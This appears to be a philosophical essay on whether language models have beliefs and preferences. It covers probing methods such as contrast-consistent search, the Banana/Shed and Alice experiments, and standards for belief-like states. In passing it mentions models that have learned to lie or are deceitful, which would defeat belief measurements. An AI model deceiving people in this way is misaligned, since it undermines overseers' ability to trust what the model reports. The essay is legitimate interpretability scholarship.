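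| Policy | Picked at random | Best for a random reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen and stay | ¼ | ½ | 2 |
| Go to the hall and stay | ¼ | ½ | 2 |
| Never move | ¼ | 0 | 0 |
| Change rooms at every step | ¼ | 0 | 0 |

A robot that heads for the kitchen from wherever we put it now looks as though it has a goal, and one that keeps changing rooms doesn't. This agrees with common sense, but only because we assumed that rewards depend on which room the robot is in. If rewards could depend on movements, the robot that keeps changing rooms would maximize a reward given for each change. We therefore have to supply the assumption that goals are about results.

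### Asking a language model what it prefers

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text, and it may seem easier to find out what it wants, since a researcher can ask it. The researcher could show the model pairs of possible outcomes, have it choose one from each pair, and check whether its choices ever form a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Orderly answers would be good evidence that the model wasn't choosing at random. If it tossed a coin for each pair, its choices among any three outcomes would form a circle a quarter of the time. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and the chance that 45 coin tosses would produce no circles is about one in ten million.

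But a program can choose consistently without wanting anything. If it always chose the outcome whose description came first alphabetically, its preferences would be complete, free of cycles, and consistent by any ordinary standard, so Dietrich and colleagues' conditions would give us no reason to doubt that it wanted those outcomes. We would discover the rule only by rewording the descriptions, because we assume that anyone who wants malaria cured wants it however the outcome is described. Another program might always choose the outcome it read first. It too could appear to have settled preferences if a researcher showed it each pair in only one order, and she would have to reverse the order to discover that it didn't.

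A model could pass these tests and still have preferences that appear only when someone asks about them. Like beliefs under the assent theory, such preferences would not help predict what the model does. To find out whether the model wants malaria cured, the researcher would have to give it a task in which its choices affect that outcome, without asking what it prefers, and see whether its earlier answers predict those choices. She would still have to assume that the model understands the task and that, if it wants malaria cured, it will usually try to bring that about.

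## Do language models meet the logical requirements for having beliefs?

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that it is sometimes correct to say that a machine has beliefs, even a machine as simple as a thermostat. His thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its only goal is for the room to be OK. It has no beliefs about other things, such as the weather or whether the heating is on.

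McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to talk about beliefs to understand a thermostat. But when it got too hot upstairs in his house, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve, but talking about beliefs had given him a short list of faults to check. He expected it to be most useful with machines whose workings people understand poorly, and language models are such machines.

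He proposed judging a whole set of beliefs at once. A good set contains some obvious consequences of its members, is as consistent as possible and changes sensibly with what the machine observes. It also makes the machine's behaviour look like an attempt to reach its goals, and is no larger than it needs to be, which rules out ascribing beliefs to stones. The thermostat does well on consistency, but only because it never has more than one of its three beliefs at a time, and it doesn't reason. A language model will answer questions about almost anything, so these criteria would be much harder for it to meet, and meeting them would be more informative.

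Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, also discusses a thermostat, which represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. He calls such states *generalized* propositional attitudes, partly to avoid arguing about whether machines have minds. He wants researchers to find out which whole propositions an AI system represents and what attitude it takes to them. A model whose concepts of killing and of humans are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A model that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have one as its goal. Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes.

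### Three places to look

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. This calculation goes through many layers, each producing a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model to predict an enormous amount of text. Then they usually fine-tune it, for example by having people rate its answers and adjusting it to produce more answers like the ones they prefer.

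The most obvious place to look for a model's beliefs is in what it writes. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, turn this into a definition of credence. They ask the model "Is it the case that P?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes" and "sure", and then of all the ways of disagreeing. On their definition,

credence in P = agreeing ÷ (agreeing + disagreeing).

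Suppose someone asks a model whether the pharmacy is open, and it gives a probability of 0.56 to agreeing, 0.24 to disagreeing and 0.2 to changing the subject. Its credence that the pharmacy is open is 0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.7. When asked whether the pharmacy is *not* open, it gives 0.4 to agreeing and 0.4 to disagreeing, so its credence in that is 0.5. The two credences add up to 1.2 rather than 1. The definition allows this because Hofweber and colleagues want it to apply to irrational models too.

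This is a numerical version of the assent theory, and it has a similar weakness. It describes how the model would answer a question, which may not help predict what else the model will do. Hofweber and colleagues say that it covers only "revealed belief" and wouldn't work for a model that had learned to lie.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the model rather than in its behaviour. An economist can find out which of two things a woman thinks more likely by offering her a dollar if she picks the true one, but a language model has no use for money. But researchers with access to a model can read all its activations, change any of them, and rerun it from the same state as often as they like, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought models did too little for their behaviour to reveal much. That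 is less true now that developers let models run programs and carry out long tasks.

The third possibility is that the beliefs belong to a character. If a user asks for a letter from someone who thinks the earth is flat, the model will write that the earth is flat. We wouldn't attribute this belief to a novelist who wrote the same letter. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues suggest in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text from the internet. So a researcher who finds something like a belief inside a model may have found the model's representation of somebody else's belief. Two characters can also contradict each other without the model being inconsistent, just as they can in a novel.

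### Scores that add up to one

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to use logic to find a model's beliefs. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be. They thought few other features of a statement would follow these rules, so anything inside a model that did would probably represent what the model took to be true. Researchers could then find it without knowing which statements were true.

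Burns and colleagues wrote out each of many yes-or-no questions with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activations for each version. They then trained a *probe*, a small separate program that reads activations. It gave each version a score between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that this version was true. Call the two scores p(yes) and p(no). Their method, contrast-consistent search, adjusts the probe to make this penalty as small as possible on average:

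[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]².

The first part is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The second part is there because a probe could otherwise avoid any penalty by giving everything a score of 0.5. Here are some possible scores for the question about cats:

| p(yes) | p(no) | First part | Second part | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
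| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show that a probe gets no penalty whether it is certain that cats are mammals or certain that they aren't. So the method sorts the answers into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

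Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, even after those were corrected for bias towards one answer. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions in front of each new one. Most of the models weren't affected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The model seemed to still contain the right answers even when it gave wrong ones.

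### A banana, a shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the rules Burns and colleagues used don't single out truth, because *any* yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy them. Take whether a question mentions an animal. Give the answer "yes" a score of 1 and "no" a score of 0 if it does, and the reverse if it doesn't:

| Question | p(yes) | p(no) | Penalty | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
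| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Are whales fish? | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Is Paris in Spain? | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |

This probe only detects animals, and it misclassifies whales. But it gets a perfect result because its scores always add up to 1 and are always confident.

The proof doesn't show that the method would pick such a probe in practice. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with probes that had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. On Chinchilla, a large model, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and many had learned to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

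They then replaced these words with the opinion of a supposed expert called Alice, which real text might contain. With "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" in the prompt, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the probes had to identify the topics of short texts. The prompt included examples in which Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, although they did well on other topics.

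Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to have found a state that represents Alice's beliefs. In the experiment with the reviews, the probes may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", occurred twice. But they suspect that later methods of this kind will have similar problems, because they expect powerful models to be able to simulate other people's beliefs. If Alice's opinions are consistent, a record of them will be consistent too, so testing for more logical rules won't necessarily help. Contrast-consistent search first removes the most obvious difference between the two versions of a question, which is that one ends in "yes" and the other in "no". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a follow-up paper, explains the difficulty by pointing out that the next most prominent difference needn't be the one between true and false.

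So respecting negation may be necessary for belief, but it isn't sufficient. Even as a necessary condition it holds only roughly, since a traveller who remembers one ferry timetable and has heard about another can have opposed beliefs about when the ferry leaves. If a state gave high scores to nearly every statement and also to its negation, we could reasonably deny that it was a state of belief. But a state that always gave them opposite scores could still be tracking something other than truth, such as whether a text mentions bananas.

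### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein list four standards for belief-like states inside a language model. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy:* it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- *Coherence:* it roughly follows the laws of logic or probability, works for compound statements, and treats "the cup is to the right of the dog" like "the dog is to the left of the cup".
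- *Uniformity:* researchers can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or job applicants.
- *Use:* the model draws on it in deciding what to write, in the way that someone draws on a belief.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a probe's accuracy isn't enough to show that it has found a model's beliefs. They tested a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on true and false statements, none of which contained a "not". When they added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. A probe that had only learned to detect that "Paris" and "capital of France" go together would fail in this way. The result shows a failure in the probe, though, and the model itself may have handled negation correctly.

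There is also some weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the pattern separating true statements from false ones seems to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a practical requirement, since a highly scattered record of the truth would be of little use to anyone trying to read it. They also note that many theories of belief don't require internal representations at all. I would therefore treat uniformity as a standard for measuring beliefs rather than for having them. Cherniak's conditions don't require a believer to store every belief in the same format.

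The standard of use is much closer to Cherniak's, because it requires beliefs to affect what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user who wants to save money and asks which of two similar record players to buy, one for $50 and one for $75. A researcher changes the activations that seem to represent "75 is bigger than 50" so that they represent it as false. If the model now recommends the $75 record player "because it is cheaper", it was probably using those activations as a belief. It had to combine what they represented with the two prices and the user's goal.

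In a simpler experiment of this kind, Marks and Tegmark altered activations and checked whether the model still judged statements such as "Paris is in France" correctly. This shows whether a state affects what the model says about that statement. The test alone can't rule out that the state has no other effect, like a belief under the assent theory. The record players are a better test because they require an inference. Even then, the researcher needs some idea of what the model is trying to do, because an honest model and a deceitful one would write different things, though true beliefs would help both.

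A character's beliefs could also pass this test while the model was writing as that character. To show that a belief was the model's own, a researcher would have to find that it influenced the model's behavior in many roles. For example, when the model writes as a believer in a flat earth, it might still need to represent the earth as round to work out which arguments the character has to answer.

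### Predicting text and aiming at truth

Some sceptics think language models are the wrong kind of thing to have beliefs. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use the name "bibliotechnism" for the view that language models, like photocopiers or printing presses, pass on information without creating any. Models do write new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that these can inherit their meaning from the human text they derive from. They see a more serious challenge to bibliotechnism in cases where a model seems to refer to something new.

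Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what training rewards with how a system earns the reward. People evolved under selection for leaving descendants, and they managed it partly by keeping track of the truth about some things. This is a good reply, but it only shows that a text predictor *could* have beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein go further, arguing that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of what it takes to represent something. They treat a model's dispositions to act as a separate question.

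Hofweber and colleagues grant that models represent the world, but doubt that all these representations are beliefs. If you falsely believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, your belief is defective simply because it is false, but there is nothing wrong with merely imagining it. In the first stage of a model's training, its representations are only supposed to help it predict text, so a false one that improves its predictions isn't defective. They conclude that a model with only this training has no beliefs and can't be irrational. Like a toaster, it is *arational*, meaning the norms of rationality don't apply to it.

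In their view, this can change when developers fine-tune the model to be truthful, train it on text selected for its truth, or connect it to the world through a camera. Its states may then acquire the aim of being true and become beliefs, and the norms of consistency will apply to them. To extend these norms to credences, Hofweber and colleagues use an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. Go back to the model with a credence of 0.7 that the pharmacy is open and 0.5 that it isn't. We can measure its error by squaring the distance between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one) and adding the squares:

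| Credences | Error if the pharmacy is open | Error if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The credences in the second row are closer to the truth in either case. Joyce proved that credences that break the laws of probability can always be improved in this way. This gives an agent that cares about truth a reason to be coherent that doesn't depend on betting. Like the betting argument, Joyce's argument concerns what credences ought to be, so it doesn't show that an incoherent model has no credences.

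I am not convinced by Hofweber and colleagues' view that the first stage of training, which teaches a model to predict text, can't produce beliefs. Suppose two models have exactly the same activations and behavior, but developers trained one to predict text and the other to be truthful. On this view, only the second might have beliefs. Belief then can't help explain what the models do, because the same explanation works equally well for both. Hofweber and colleagues also admit that human raters may reward answers the raters *think* are true, so even fine-tuning may not connect a model directly to the truth. Still, training on text full of contradictions gives a model a source of inconsistency that people don't have.

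### Four readings of a contradiction

Suppose a model says in one conversation that the capital of Nigeria is Lagos, and in another that it is Abuja. (Abuja replaced Lagos in 1991.) There are at least four ways to understand this, and we would expect to find different things in each case:

| Reading | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| It has no belief about the capital | Small changes of wording change the answer, and nothing else it does depends on which city it names |
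| Its beliefs are fragmented | Each answer belongs to a certain kind of situation, where the model also draws sensible conclusions from it |
| Its belief changed | It gives one answer until it reads something relevant, and then keeps to the other |
| Its answers don't express its belief | The answers vary, but it does equally well at tasks that require knowing the capital |

A change of belief is the easiest of these to check. Developers usually stop adjusting a model's internal settings before releasing it, so unless the model has some form of memory, each new conversation starts from the same state. The model can learn from what it reads during a conversation, but a contradiction between two new conversations can't be a change of belief.

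A model that gives different answers in different conversations might not be contradicting itself. Programs usually pick each token partly at random, according to the model's probabilities. A model that gives "Lagos" a probability of 0.3 will say "Lagos" in about three out of ten conversations, even though it is in the same state in all ten. This looks more like uncertainty than two opposed beliefs, so researchers should compare the probabilities behind the answers as well as the answers themselves.

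The most suggestive example is UnifiedQA, which gave worse answers after reading wrong ones while the probe stayed accurate. Burns and colleagues took this to mean that its answers didn't express what it knew. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments mean we can't be sure the probe was detecting the model's beliefs, but something in the model must have distinguished right answers from wrong ones for the probe to be right 83.8 per cent of the time. Fragmentation would also explain this if the information was available for some purposes but not for answering. To decide between these two explanations, we would need to know whether the model could use the information in another task while still giving wrong answers.

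Differences in wording are harder to interpret. When Burns and colleagues worded the same questions in about nine different ways, the accuracy of the models' own answers typically varied by about 6 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the probes. Farquhar and colleagues found that telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally made the probes more accurate on questions designed to bring out common misconceptions. If rewording a question changes a model's answer but not what is being asked, that is some evidence that the model has no settled belief. But telling a model to interpret a question literally can change what is being asked, and people given that instruction would answer differently too.

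Contradictions in the training text can also produce contradictory answers. Hofweber and colleagues describe work in which Hase and others trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text, so that they could control how much the text contradicted itself. The model's probabilities seemed to follow the degree of contradiction in the text. If half the text names Lagos as Nigeria's capital and half names Abuja, a credence of 0.5 in each is reasonable. A credence of 0.8 in each would be incoherent, although a model might give those credences if it had learned to agree with whichever city the question mentioned. Hofweber and colleagues point out that without knowing what a model was trained on, it is hard to tell whether its inconsistency is a failure or an accurate imitation of inconsistent text.

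These measurements date from between 2022 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current models. But a contradiction in a newer model would still be open to all four readings, and it would be weak evidence that the model had no beliefs, because people contradict themselves too. Cherniak's minimum requires some useful inferences. A chatbot seems to make one when a user tells it that the pharmacy shuts at noon on Sundays and that it is two o'clock on a Sunday, and the chatbot advises him not to go. A sceptic has to say that the chatbot only writes what someone who made the inference would write. We can test this by giving the model a task in which it has to use the conclusion without stating it.

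The same kind of task could test what a model believes about the capital of Nigeria. We could have the model address a hundred letters to government ministries there, without mentioning capitals. If it addresses them all to Abuja after telling us that the capital is Lagos, the answer "Lagos" probably didn't express its belief. If it chooses Lagos whenever the letter is about history and Abuja whenever it is about visas, its beliefs are probably fragmented. And if the city depends on something like whether the letter begins with "Dear Sir", we should doubt that the model has any belief about where the ministries are.
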